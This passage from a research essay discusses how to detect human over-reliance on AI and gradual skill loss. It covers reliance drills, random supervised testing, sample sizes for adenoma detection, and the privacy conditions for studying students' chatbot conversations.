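A failed drill does not always show over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following the AI on a problem that one would solve better alone. A medical student who never learned about heart sounds will fail the drill without being over-reliant, and needs teaching rather than a warning about AI. To distinguish over-reliance from a lack of knowledge, the investigator has to give the same person similar problems without the AI. A person may also fail because they were busy that afternoon.

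Passing a drill can also be misleading. Staff who know that drills are under way may report anything unusual, so the investigator should also count how often they reject correct advice. Staff may also warn one another, or be alert only while the programme lasts. Hunter and colleagues recognise that people might start ignoring good advice or turn to AI systems their employer doesn't monitor, so they recommend a debriefing after every drill.

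Researchers could plant a few errors at the end of the trial of a default to test whether either group had become better at checking. They would have to correct each error at once, because a student who misses one has just studied a wrong method.

### What routine monitoring would need

Health professionals in New York had to report window falls, which is how injury researchers knew the falls were declining. Nobody can report the loss of a skill in this way, because it happens gradually and often goes unnoticed. Researchers would have to look for it by regularly testing a random sample of people, under supervision and without AI, on the same skills each time.

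ALEKS comes closest to this, because its college placement assessment randomly assigns one in every 30 questions. But *Faster Completion, Less Learning* gives a very imprecise estimate of the loss, because so few answers to these questions came from supervised tests. Halving the width of the estimate's plausible range would take roughly four times as many answers, or about 27,000. That seems feasible for a company whose platform serves more than four million students a year, but the supervision would be expensive.

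School marks are a poor substitute. They mostly reflect what students hand in, and Fan points out that a student who delegated an assignment and one who learned from a dialogue can submit indistinguishable work. Fan also analysed an existing set of chats and marks from 181 university students. The students did much better on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes. Someone therefore has to design tests for monitoring that match the content of the assisted work.

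At work, the number of examinations needed is a serious obstacle. To notice a fall in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas from 28% of patients to 25%, hospitals would need about 3,400 examinations without AI before the change and as many after it. The Polish study had fewer than 800 in each period, so many hospitals would have to pool their records. They would also have to keep switching the AI off, which could leave some growths undetected if the AI generally helps. Showing doctors recorded examinations would be safer, although they may watch more carefully when they know it is a test.

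Explaining why a skill is declining requires more information than detecting the decline. Fan proposes recruiting students who agree to share their ordinary conversations with an assistant, coding which parts of the thinking the student and the assistant each did, and linking the results to immediate tests, later tests and tests on new problems. This would need thousands of students. Unless the study included a randomised default or something similar, it would still compare people who chose how to use AI.

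Such a record would reveal sensitive details about a student, including what they don't understand, how often they give up and what they ask late at night, and the tests would add a measure of their ability. Fan requires that students be able to refuse without academic penalty, that researchers rather than the teachers who mark them control the data, and that nobody use the labels for important decisions about an individual. Fan also wants regular checks on whether the coding misjudges students who speak several languages or have disabilities.

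Under these conditions, students who copy most of their work are probably the least likely to consent, which would make the results look too favourable. Dropping the conditions would not solve this, because students who feel watched can move to another chatbot. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with reliance drills, which exist to identify individuals. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course for people who keep failing. Employees are unlikely to believe that these are the only consequences if their manager sees the results.

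Much of the monitoring doesn't require access to conversations. A yearly test of a random sample shows whether a skill is declining, without any information about anyone's AI use. To measure the effect of a default, a computer can assign each student's starting mode at random, and researchers then need only the student's test score and starting mode. They can do this without showing the company the scores or the school what students typed. They would learn whether the default worked but not how students used it. To find that out, they could ask a smaller group of volunteers to share their conversations.
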